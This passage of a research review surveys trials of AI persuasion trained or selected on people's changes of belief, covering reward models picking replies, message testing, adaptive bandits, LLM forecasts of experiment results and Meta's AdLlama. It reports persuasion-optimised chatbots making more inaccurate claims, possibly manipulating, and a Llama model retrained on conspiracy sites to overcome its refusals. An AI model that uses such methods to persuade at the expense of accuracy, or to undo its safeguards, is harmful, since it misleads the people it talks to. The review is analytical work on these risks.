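Reading replies may matter more when people hold a belief for unusual reasons. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes research in which people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory and a chatbot responded to those reasons. The conversations reduced belief when the chatbot offered evidence and alternative explanations that addressed the person's own arguments. The effect disappeared when the researchers told it to persuade without counterevidence, so engaging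 with someone's reasons was not enough without facts. This comparison doesn't show whether the same facts would have worked if the chatbot hadn't first heard the person's reasons.

### Knowing the person in advance

A model can also receive information about someone before the conversation starts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in the 2025 UK experiments. The simplest added the participant's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, to the model's instructions. The other two also used details such as age, education and party, either to fine-tune the persuading model or to help a reward model choose its replies. On average, personal data increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 pp, from a base of 8.5 pp, and no method added more than 1 pp.

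One explanation is that people reveal the useful information during the conversation anyway. The tailored message in the American experiments tests this, because its readers could not reply. It did no better than the generic message, which suggests that this kind of personal data is of little use even when the model has no other way to learn about someone.

The average gain from personal data could be small even if the effect on a few people were large. If personal data made a model 20 pp more persuasive with 2% of people and no more persuasive with anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.4 pp. That is about the size of the gain in the UK experiments, though nothing in their results suggests this pattern. The data came from short questionnaires. A companion chatbot that has talked to someone every day for months would have much more information about them, and neither set of experiments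 tested a chatbot like that.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

The petition experiments show how much the value of feedback depends on what it measures. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in two studies, run in September 2025 and March 2026. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a real petition. A conversation with an AI, averaging about seven minutes, increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 percentage points in the second.

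Because effects on attitudes and effects on signing had a low correlation in the first study, a campaign that selects instructions by their effects on attitudes may not gain more signatures. The researchers told some models to argue with facts about the issue, the approach that had worked best in the 2025 experiments on attitudes, and gave others instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. The fact-based instructions had almost three times the effect of the random ones on support for the petition, but they increased signing by 12 pp, compared with 13 pp for the random instructions.

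The attitude effects were larger in conditions where participants felt they had learned more, with a correlation of 0.87 in the first study. The correlation for the effects on signing was −0.15, indistinguishable from zero. People may already know enough to support a cause and need only a prompt to act on it. That would fit the earlier finding that most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters.

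The choice of strategy also mattered less for signing than having the conversation at all. All eight strategies in the second study worked, and the best, which combined the others, beat the average by only 4 percentage points. Some of this advantage may be luck, because the top result in a comparison tends to be an overestimate. A campaign that tested these strategies on signatures could therefore expect to gain at most a few points on top of an effect of about 20.

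The small spread between strategies also makes a correlation with attitudes harder to detect. Signing a petition takes little effort, so the results may not extend to actions that require more of people, such as changing their vote.

### The feedback these models already had

The expert study used models that had not been trained on persuasion results, but their instructions to argue with information were selected using such results. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions in the 2025 UK experiments. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

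Choosing the winning instructions could account for much of the AI's lead over elite debaters. Without the instructions' 2.3 pp advantage, the lead would fall from 4.6 to about 2.3 pp. This estimate is rough because the two studies used mostly different models. The contribution could be larger, because in 2025 the fact-based instructions helped the most persuasive models more than they helped an older version of GPT-4o. The donation trial has the same limitation, since its instructions told the model to explain what a donation would achieve, an approach that had worked in the petition experiments.

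A campaigner might have guessed this simple lesson without the data, but other reasonable guesses would have been wrong. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the audience's own values, has support in the psychology of persuasion, but it did worse than having no strategy. A campaigner who relied on theory alone could have made the chatbot less persuasive.

Selecting instructions by their effect on attitudes also favoured instructions that led to less accurate claims. The selected instructions asked for high-quality facts, but when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed them, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people were persuaded. A version of Llama told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

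The campaign's feedback would not reveal the problem. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had made things up. A group that chose its car-charge chatbot only by changes in opinion could therefore end up with one that misinforms residents, without anyone asking for that or noticing it.

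Developers' own training is a second source of hidden feedback, but some evidence suggests that models can become more persuasive without it. In the 2025 experiments, researchers gave open models of different sizes the same general chat training, with no data on persuasion. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining increased the persuasive effect by 1.83 percentage points. This supports the view that models become more persuasive as their general ability improves.

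The pattern was much less clear among commercial models, where the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in computing power was 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to +1.85. In a direct comparison, one version of GPT-4o was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the other, about twice the gain that open models got from a tenfold increase in computing power. The more persuasive version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 pp lower. User ratings may not be the cause of its greater persuasiveness, since its undisclosed post-training might have encouraged longer and more detailed answers.

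The developers of the models that beat the debaters also keep their methods private, so the models' success does not show that an AI system can reach this level without learning from people's reactions. Testing what such learning adds requires records that link conversations to changes in belief. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the expert study, does not let the researchers share most of their records, partly to protect privacy and partly because transcripts marked with persuasion outcomes could help someone train a more persuasive model.

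## Randomized trials of models trained on changes of belief

The largest test of training on such records is part of the 2025 UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### Three rounds of conversations

The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and used 19 models and 707 political positions on subjects from housing to defence. The participants were 42,357 adults in the UK who do paid surveys on the website Prolific. The headline figure of 76,977 participants counts some of them more than once, because people could join several rounds.

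Each participant answered three questions about a position, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. The researchers then randomly assigned most of them a model and one of eight persuasion strategies for it to follow, while a control group chatted about something non-political, such as cats or working from home. Afterwards everyone answered the three questions again.

The winter round, with 29,560 participants, supplied the training data. A round of 27,605 participants that began in March 2025 compared models with and without persuasion training. A round of 19,812 participants that began in April repeated part of that comparison on newer commercial models.

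### Imitating successful conversations

The simpler training method was supervised fine-tuning. To choose the examples, the researchers first discarded conversations from models that had persuaded people less than a single message from GPT-4o. For the rest, they predicted each person's final rating from their starting rating, the issue, and details such as age, education and politics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final rating most exceeded the prediction. Without the comparison to a prediction, the examples would have included many conversations with people who were easy to persuade.

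Two open Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, were then trained on 9,270 of these conversations. On average, they became only 0.26 percentage points more persuasive (95% confidence interval −0.17 to +0.69).

One likely reason is that a single person's change of opinion is weak evidence about the quality of a conversation. The published standard errors imply that final ratings had a standard deviation of about 15 points, even after adjusting for where people started. Suppose the quality of conversations had a standard deviation of 2 points, a figure invented for illustration. The quarter of conversations with the best results would then be only about 0.3 points better than average in quality, because most of them ended well for other reasons. A model that imitated them perfectly would gain only about 0.3 pp, even if it trained on thousands of them.

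Training a model to imitate successful conversations also leaves out the failed ones. A chatbot trained only on successful conversations about a car charge may copy the bus timetables in them, even if timetables were just as common in conversations that changed nobody's mind.

### Choosing each reply by its predicted effect

The other method used failures as well as successes. It worked in three steps:

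1. The researchers cut 56,283 conversations from the winter round into overlapping pieces: the first turn, the first two turns, and so on.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to read a piece and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. To keep this reward model from fitting quirks of the data, they also had it predict the person's next message, whether the person would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation.
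3. In new conversations, the reward model chose each reply from 12 drafts, or from 20 in the April round.

Because the reward model predicts the effect of the whole conversation, it can give a high score to a reply that helps to persuade someone later on, such as a question about their commute. But it was trained on conversations that ordinary models had continued, so it would probably give too low a score to an opening that works only with a skilled follow-up missing from those conversations.

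This method increased the persuasive effect of the Llama models by 2.32 pp (95% CI 1.89 to 2.75), whether or not they had also been fine-tuned. For commercial models, the change was −0.08 pp in the March round and +0.80 pp in the April round, a weighted average of +0.63 pp (95% CI 0.21 to 1.05). A few participants left before the final questions. Counting them as having no change in belief lowers the Llama gain to 2.22 pp and the commercial average to 0.56 pp.

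### How much of the effect came from feedback

Dividing the reward model's gain by the total effect gives the share of persuasive power that the added feedback supplied.

| Model and round | Effect without reward model | Effect with reward model | Share from reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, March | 5.93 pp | 8.97 pp | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, March | 7.64 pp | 9.76 pp | 22% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 8.38 pp | 8.09 pp | none |
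| GPT-4o (August 2024), March | 8.55 pp | 8.40 pp | none |
| GPT-4.5, March | 11.44 pp | 11.50 pp | 1% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), April | 8.62 pp | 8.89 pp | 3% |
| Grok-3, April | 9.05 pp | 9.66 pp | 6% |
| GPT-4.5, April | 10.51 pp | 11.78 pp | 11% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025), April | 11.76 pp | 12.74 pp | 8% |

On average, the reward model accounted for about a quarter of the open models' effect and about 6% of the commercial models'. The estimates for individual commercial models are too noisy to rank the models. GPT-4.5, for example, gained almost nothing from the reward model in March and 1.27 percentage points in April, a difference that could be due to chance. These shares exclude the effect of any feedback the models were trained on before the experiment.

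For the Llama models, the share may overstate the value of outcome feedback. A version of GPT-4o chose their replies, and it may have been good at recognising a persuasive argument before it saw any results. The experiments had no group in which an ordinary GPT-4o chose the replies, so they can't separate this existing skill from the effect of the feedback. When GPT-4o judged drafts from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the gain was close to zero in both rounds. A stronger judge is less likely to explain the April gains of GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o, since the judge was probably no more capable than they were.

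Hackenburg and colleagues report that this method made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o, with a fine-tuned GPT-4o choosing every reply. They warn that people with little computing power could therefore build persuasive systems that bypass the big developers' safeguards. Anyone avoiding OpenAI's safeguards would also have to train an open model to choose the replies, which the experiments did not test.

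Using results to choose a chatbot's instructions is much simpler than using them to train a reward model, and it worked at least as well. The instruction to argue with facts had a 2.3 pp advantage, which matches the reward model's gain on open models and is more than three times its average gain on commercial ones. A campaign group might therefore get most of the available benefit by testing a few sets of instructions for its car-charge chatbot, without training anything.

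The 3.50 percentage point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is larger than the reward model's average gains, but it is evidence about undisclosed post-training, not about outcome feedback. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that OpenAI added in April 2025 cannot have caused the gap, because the newer version dates from 27 March.

### Why commercial models gained less

Choosing among drafts helps only if the drafts differ. If their true effects follow a bell curve, the expected gain from choosing the best of 12 is roughly:

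gain ≈ 1.6 × spread of the drafts' true effects × accuracy of the reward model

The spread is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, and the accuracy is the correlation between predicted and true effects. The 1.6 is how many standard deviations the best of 12 random draws lies above the average. If all 12 drafts make the same case for the car charge in slightly different words, choosing among them gains almost nothing, even with a perfect reward model.

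Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this happened. Commercial developers' post-training may make a model's answers more consistent, so the reward model has less varied answers to choose from.

The results count against two other explanations for the commercial models' small gains. The reward model's unfamiliarity with their style seems an unlikely cause, because much of its training data came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, which gained almost nothing. It also seems unlikely that people had little room left to be persuaded, because the two most persuasive models in the April round gained the most, although chance could have produced that order.

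Llama-3.1-405B was pretrained with about as much computing power as the estimate for GPT-4o, yet the reward model added 2.12 percentage points to its effect, so raw capability does not explain the difference well either. This complicates the prediction that training on results will help strong models less than weak ones. Commercial models did gain less, but seemingly because of their post-training rather than their size.

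That post-training may have already taught commercial models most of what the reward model would select for, in which case more feedback would add little. Or it may only have made their drafts similar, in which case more varied drafts could restore the gain. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by having a commercial model write each of its 12 drafts with a different strategy.

### Why the gains could be larger

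The 2025 experiments randomly assigned one strategy to each conversation, and all the drafts followed it. When the instructions called for storytelling, the reward model could pick the best story but could not switch to facts. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore call their estimate a likely lower bound. The design let them separate the effect of choosing replies from the effect of choosing instructions, but a real campaign would have no reason to restrict the model this way.

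More drafts would also help, though with diminishing returns. The best of 100 draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.6 for the best of 12. If the reward model stayed equally accurate, 100 drafts would raise the open models' gain from 2.3 to about 3.6 percentage points. But its accuracy would probably fall, because a larger pool contains more drafts that score well by mistake. Reinforcement learning could go further by making rare but effective replies the model's usual ones.

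To estimate what all the methods could achieve together, Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to predict which combinations of model, instructions, training and personal data would work best. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, the average effect was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp across all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 pp, compared with 15.2 pp. These gains are larger than the reward model's because they also come from choosing the best models and instructions, which a campaign could do too if it had its own test results.

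### Immediate opinions, later opinions and actions

The reward model learned from opinions people gave right after a conversation. The researchers recontacted only participants from the winter round, which came before they had trained any models for persuasion, so it is unknown whether the reward model's gain lasts.

In that follow-up, about 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained after a month. The conversations were initially almost 3 percentage points more persuasive than GPT-4o's single messages, but a month later both had an effect of about 3 points. A gain in immediate persuasion can therefore disappear even when some of the persuasion lasts.

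Predicting opinions better would not necessarily lead more people to act. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the eight strategies' effects on support varied more than tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, while their effects on signing differed much less. If drafts differ as little as strategies do in their effect on signing, selecting drafts with a reward model that predicts signatures would mean selecting among smaller differences than with one that predicts opinions.

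### The cost in accuracy

To check accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' ratings.

Using the reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points (95% CI 1.31 to 3.13). Among commercial models, where it increased persuasion less, the estimated declines were 1.20 points in March and 0.30 points in April, and chance could explain both.

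Imitating successful conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points, without a detectable gain in persuasion. Accuracy may have risen because many of the examples came from GPT-4o. In the winter round, 85% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 69% for the smaller Llama and 74% for the larger one.

Inaccurate claims were much more common when several methods were combined. In the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects, the models made an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

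When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to fabricate information, its persuasive effect was 0.73 pp lower than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, with a confidence interval from −1.74 to +0.28. This suggests that false claims are not what makes these systems persuasive, but the test is weak because the instruction to fabricate reduced the share of accurate claims by only 2.51 pp. It can't show what would happen if most of a model's claims were false.

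A comparison across all the experimental conditions also showed that, for a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were never significantly more persuasive. In the April round, they were about 0.30 percentage points less persuasive for each inaccurate claim.

On this evidence, rewarding immediate changes of opinion neither encourages false claims as such nor discourages them, so accuracy can fall when training favours something else that comes with more errors. A developer could add a penalty for false claims to the reward, but the experiments did not test whether that would make the model less persuasive.

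It is also unclear what the reward model was selecting for. It led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At the researchers' estimate of 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain. Participants felt they had learned slightly more, so the rest may have come from claims that were better chosen or better explained, but it could also have come from tone, timing or pressure. A campaign that used such a reward model without studying its choices would not know whether the model was rewarding clear explanations or manipulation.

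### Training on pairs of arguments

No published trial appears to have used reinforcement learning on real people's changes of belief. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* used it only with a language model as the listener. The closest later trial is from Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, who trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B in three stages:

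- They trained it on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused requests to be persuasive.
- They fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, without selecting the arguments by their results.
- They used readers' ratings in the same dataset to form pairs of arguments for the same claim, where one had changed a rating by over 2 points more than the other. A method called identity preference optimization then made the model favour the more effective argument in each pair.

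Only the last stage used outcome feedback. Dalmiere and colleagues tested each stage by randomly assigning 835 people in the US to five groups. Each person read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. Depending on the group, the texts came from one of the three stages, came from GPT-4, or were neutral.

Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model. Training on the pairs added only 0.03. With about 167 people per group, the margin of error on the 0.03 is roughly 0.2 either way, so a second gain as large as the first is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

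The pairs might not have helped for several reasons. Each pair compared two recorded changes of rating, which could have differed more because of the readers than because of the arguments. The researchers also used a learning rate at least ten times lower than in the earlier stages, so this training may have changed the model very little. They chose the training settings based on whether another language model judged the output coherent, rather than on whether the output persuaded people.

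The trial may also have been poor at detecting persuasion. GPT-4's texts had no more effect than the neutral ones, even though Argyle and colleagues found that most formats using GPT-4 moved American opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Finally, the model learned only from reactions to a fixed set of existing arguments. Reinforcement learning on live conversations would let it try new arguments and learn from how people react.

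## Records of campaigns that test their messages

In the 2025 UK experiments, choosing a model's instructions by their results helped at least as much as training a reward model. Political campaigns in the United States have chosen advertisements the same way for years, and their records show how much this testing helps.

### An archive of 617 advertisements

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments that 51 campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 video ads, all supporting Democrats or attacking Republicans, and about 500,000 respondents. The researchers had the complete archive, so campaigns could not withhold unsuccessful tests. The ads predate ChatGPT, so the archive measures the value of testing messages that people made.

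In each experiment, Swayable showed randomly chosen respondents one of the campaign's ads or a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving. Respondents then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

Measured effects differ from ad to ad even when the ads are equally persuasive, because each ad has a different sample of viewers. Hewitt and colleagues therefore estimated the spread of true effects, which is the standard deviation after removing this sampling error. "Downballot" races in the table are those below the presidency.

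| Races | Average effect on vote choice | Spread of true effects | Spread as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 downballot | 2.3 pp | 1.4 pp | 0.63 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.2 pp | 0.5 pp | 0.40 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 pp | 0.3 pp | 0.40 |

(The shares come from unrounded figures. The article's text gives the 2018 spread as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4.)

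The researchers also measured how favourably respondents saw the candidates. Across both outcomes, they estimated the spread at 0.51 of the average effect, so an ad 50% more persuasive than average is not unusual. The estimate for the 2020 downballot races is uncertain, however. The confidence interval for the spread in vote-choice effects runs from 0 to 0.85 percentage points, so those ads may all have been about equally persuasive.

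### What wins changes between elections

Campaigns would have less need to test ads if they knew what makes an ad work. Research assistants rated each ad on features that academics or campaign professionals consider important, such as a negative tone, new facts, testimonials, and attempts to arouse anger or enthusiasm. Hewitt and colleagues then checked whether each feature was associated with larger effects.

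Only one of 39 such checks across elections gave a consistent, statistically significant result. Pushier ads made viewers more favourable to the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but the pattern did not hold for vote choice. The assistants also agreed little on which ads were pushy, with a reliability of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. In corrected estimates, the main features together explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice within a single set of races. But the features that predicted success in 2018 generally did not predict it in 2020.

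This is a problem for training on results, because a model that had learned from the 2018 tests which ads work would have learned many lessons that no longer applied in a later election. It might have found patterns that no research assistant rated, but the archive has no evidence that such patterns exist or last longer. Selection by results is less affected, because a campaign tests its ads in the same election in which it runs them. Hewitt and colleagues also reanalysed experiments that had tested policy ads twice, six months apart, and found that the ads that did better the first time tended to do better the second time.

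The archive also contains a little evidence on manipulation. Angry ads did not reliably perform better, so choosing ads by their results would not have consistently favoured them. However, the researchers measured only votes and favourability, so these records don't show whether an ad succeeded by misleading viewers or by informing them.

### The value of a test

The formula for choosing among a chatbot's drafts also gives the rough gain from running the ad with the best test result, compared with picking one at random:

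expected gain = spread of true effects × expected maximum of N standard normal draws × correlation between measured and true effects

The middle term was about 1.6 for the 12 drafts in the UK experiments. It is 1.03 for four ads, which is about the number in a typical Swayable experiment, and 1.54 for ten.

Suppose a campaign tests ten ads and the spread is 0.51 of the average effect. With perfect measurement, meaning a correlation of 1, the winner would be 79% more persuasive than the average ad (0.51 × 1.54 = 0.79). With a correlation of 0.5, the gain would be 39%.

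The calculation assumes that true effects follow a bell curve and that the campaign's own ads differ as much as those in the archive. It also assumes that the test measures what the campaign wants. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since effects on attitudes barely predicted effects on signing.

The correlation depends on how many people see each ad:

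correlation = spread / √(spread² + sampling error²)

Sampling error is the standard deviation of individual answers divided by the square root of the number of viewers. Suppose, for illustration, that this standard deviation is 30 points. The 2018 experiments had about 479 viewers per ad, which gives a correlation of 0.72 and a gain of 69% from testing ten ads. The 2020 presidential experiments had more viewers, about 717 per ad, but the ads differed so little that the correlation is only 0.29 and the gain 18%. Even if the standard deviation were only 20 points, the presidential gain would be about 25%, compared with 62% under perfect measurement.

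A noisy test also exaggerates the winning ad's lead, because the ad that comes first is usually both good and lucky. At a correlation of 0.5, its measured lead over the average is four times its true lead. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes a possible case from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In earlier tests, a message appealing to reciprocity had looked more persuasive than a standard public health message. When the researchers tested it again about two weeks later, they found no significant advantage. The first results may have been luck, or people's views of the pandemic may have hardened in the meantime.

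Hewitt and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much a campaign should spend on testing. For campaigns with media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million, the best share was about 10–13% of the budget, including the cost of making extra ads and recruiting people to watch them. If ads hardly differed, the best share would be zero. Richer campaigns gain more from testing because they can afford more of it and then show the winning ad to more people. In the simulations, the best-funded campaigns paid around $50 less per vote than small ones.

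### More drafts need more viewers

AI makes it much cheaper to write messages, but not to find people to test them on. Suppose a campaign can recruit 7,000 viewers and its ads differ in effect as little as those in the 2020 presidential race. If it splits the viewers evenly between ten ads, the expected gain is about 0.15 pp. If it uses AI to write 100 ads instead, the best is probably better than the best of ten, but only 70 people see each ad. The correlation between measured and true effects therefore falls to 0.09, and the expected gain falls to 0.08 pp.

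A campaign that already has ten decent ads is limited mainly by its ability to observe their effects. AI could still help by producing ads that differ more from one another, which would increase the gain from testing.

### From the survey to the ballot

All these figures come from people whom a company recruited to watch an ad and questioned immediately afterward. Real viewers may be distracted, and they vote weeks later. Hewitt and colleagues divided survey effects by about 100 to estimate effects in the field, so an average effect of 1.51 percentage points in their survey data became 0.015 points.

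Kalla and Broockman (2017) are even more pessimistic. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, they averaged 40 field experiments on contact and advertising in US general elections, then ran nine of their own. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero in both sets. Hewitt and colleagues start from a higher estimate, that television advertising wins about one vote per $200.

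If every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion in a real election, the percentage gain from testing stays the same, and a campaign that spends millions still wins noticeably more votes by testing. But if the differences between ads shrink faster than the average effect, testing helps less than it does in the simulations. Hewitt and colleagues know of no study that has checked which of these happens. Such a study would have to measure the tiny effects of many ads on real voters during an election.

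### Moving people to the better messages during a test

A campaign that splits its viewers evenly keeps showing weak messages until the test ends. Adaptive testing shows the messages that are doing well to more viewers while the test is still running. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to find out which pays best without wasting too many coins on the others.

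Thompson sampling is a common solution. Suppose the car-charge group is testing three messages, and after the first few hundred residents it calculates a 60% probability that the message about buses is best, 30% for air quality and 10% for parking. It then shows the messages to the next batch of residents in those proportions, recalculates, and repeats. The group gradually stops showing weak messages, but it still shows some residents a message that did badly at first by chance, so later results can correct the estimate.

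In *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022) used a version of this method to look for ways to reduce the spread of false COVID-19 cures. A simple chatbot on Facebook Messenger showed people true and false posts and asked which they would share. The researchers tested 40 combinations of labels on posts and messages to users. Their method also accounted for each person's characteristics, so it could favour different interventions for different people.

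The method barely helped during the adaptive stage, which had 4,761 participants. The researchers estimate that, compared with an even split, it improved people's sharing decisions by the equivalent of a 1% reduction in false sharing, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.743). They suggest that the algorithm initially favored combinations that only appeared effective. Some of the 40 combinations had as few as 89 participants.

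The adaptive stage was more useful for choosing what to test next. Offer-Westort and colleagues tested the most promising interventions in a second stage with 10,531 new participants, assigned in fixed proportions. A nudge to think about accuracy reduced people's intention to share false posts by 2.3 percentage points, or 4.9%. Fact-check labels and links to related articles had performed best among the post labels in the first stage, but they had no detectable effect in the second. Without the second stage, the researchers could have mistaken the best of several weak labels for effective ones.

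They also used the first-stage results to try to give each person the message that should suit them. A rule that chose among four messages did no better than giving everyone the accuracy nudge, probably because it was partly fitted to noise. A simpler rule that chose only between the nudge and a list of Facebook's tips for spotting false news reduced false sharing by 3.3 pp, one point more than the nudge alone. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. Still, it suggests that a system can learn from outcome feedback whom to target, if it has few enough options to learn about each one properly.

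### Can a forecast replace the test?

A campaign could skip testing if someone could predict which message would work best, and campaigns already pay consultants for this kind of judgement. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked 1,524 people who work in US politics and 21,247 members of the public to judge the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues. The researchers had measured these effects in an experiment, and both groups' judgements were barely better than chance. Laypeople overestimated how well the messages worked, but otherwise the professionals had no meaningful advantage. According to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, a magazine report on the study, 65% of the professionals had worked in politics for more than a decade.

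One possible reason is that consultants with years in politics have seen whether their candidates won, but almost never what effect a single message had. The result also supports the formula's comparison of a tested winner with an ad picked at random, since professionals would not have picked much better.

Experts sometimes predict the effects of messages better than laypeople do. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven messages encouraging Americans to wear masks. Academics and behavioural science practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but all the groups overestimated the effects.

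Language models have done better than this at a related task. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* covers 70 US survey experiments with 469 measured effects. The researchers had GPT-4 respond to each version of the material as a representative sample of Americans would, then compared its answers across versions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. An earlier version with slightly different data, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, put the correlation at 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering results. But it overestimated the size of the effects.

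Economics has similar results. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) found that language models seem to predict a study's result better than an average of earlier studies on the same intervention and outcome, although the two methods were tested on different sets of studies.

#### Predicting across experiments and ranking similar messages

The correlation of 0.85 almost certainly doesn't apply to a campaign's own ads. If it did, most campaign tests would be unnecessary. The 469 effects came from experiments on many topics, and it is fairly easy to guess that a vivid new fact about an obscure policy will move people more than a slogan about abortion. A campaign has to choose between ten videos about the same candidate, and their effects are harder to predict.

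If true effects across many experiments have a standard deviation of 5 pp, a forecaster whose predictions correlate with them at 0.85 makes errors of about 3 pp. If its errors are the same size for a campaign's ads, the correlation drops to 0.42 for ads whose effects vary as much as those of 2018, and to 0.11 for ads whose effects vary as much as those of the 2020 presidential race. The real drop may be smaller, because some errors, such as misjudging how firmly people hold their views on an issue, would shift its predictions for all ten ads equally and leave their order unchanged.

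Predictions are weaker in tests that come closer to the campaign's problem. The GPT-4 researchers also had the model predict 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions with the same goal. The correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), a report from the company Squoosh, tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could pick the winning version from screenshots of 330 real A/B tests of web pages. The model's agreement with the results was 0.141 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means it was right about 57% of the time if both versions win equally often. Among tests with statistically significant winners, its agreement was 0.108 and could have been due to chance.

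Dooskin also found that 44% of the recorded winners in the main collection came from tests without a significant result, and that the model's picks matched these winners more often than the reliable ones. The model's picks may reflect the same ideas about good web pages that the collection's compilers had. Dooskin argues that the model's confident picks are more trustworthy, which would let a company test only the less confident ones.

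Headlines raise the same difficulty. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) used old experiments by the website Upworthy, in which phrasing headlines as questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted a drop, but of only 0.045 points, or 0.056 after the researchers calibrated it on real results. There may also often be little difference between headlines to predict. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) set aside 4,305 headline experiments for evaluation, and in a third of them, no two headlines with the same image and opening paragraph had clearly different click rates.

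Realistic simulated answers don't guarantee good forecasts either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared three language models with two simpler statistical models, partly on data from an experiment with 11 climate interventions and 59,508 people in 62 countries. The two kinds of model predicted individual answers about equally well but differed greatly in how accurately they estimated the interventions' effects. Most of the variation in people's answers comes from views they already held, so a model can imitate those views well and still predict poorly what a message changes. Similarly, the models in Pohl and colleagues' simulations often roughly matched people's final opinions but could not identify which comments had convinced them.

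#### Forecasting first, testing second

Even a weak forecaster can help a campaign decide which ads to test. If a forecaster with a correlation of only 0.11 picks the ten most promising drafts in the campaign with 7,000 viewers and 100 AI-written ads, those ten should be about 0.06 percentage points more persuasive on average than the rest. Testing them on 700 people each then adds about 0.15 points. Together, these gains are more than twice the gain from testing all 100 drafts, and the forecasts cost almost nothing.

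The campaign could improve the forecaster by training it on past test results, as Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors did with their reward model and as Meta has done with click data for a model that writes advertisements. A political campaign would have to keep updating it, since the archive suggests that lessons from one election may not hold in the next. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that a model's ranking of interventions is coarser than it looks, and that only comparison with human data can show by how much. A campaign therefore still has to show some of its ads to people to find out whether its forecaster's correlation is 0.42 or 0.11.

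## Field trials on live commercial platforms

A political campaign has to recruit people to watch its test ads, but Facebook already records the clicks on every ad it shows. Its owner, Meta, has used those records to train a model that writes ad text.

### How Meta trained AdLlama

Businesses that advertise on Facebook can use a tool called Text Generation. An advertiser types in an ad, a language model suggests other versions, and the advertiser chooses up to five texts to run. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

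Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, compared two models for writing these suggestions. Both came from the same 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The control model had only learned to imitate rewritten ads, some by a larger model and some by hired writers. The other, AdLlama, had further training on click-through rates, the share of views that lead to a click:

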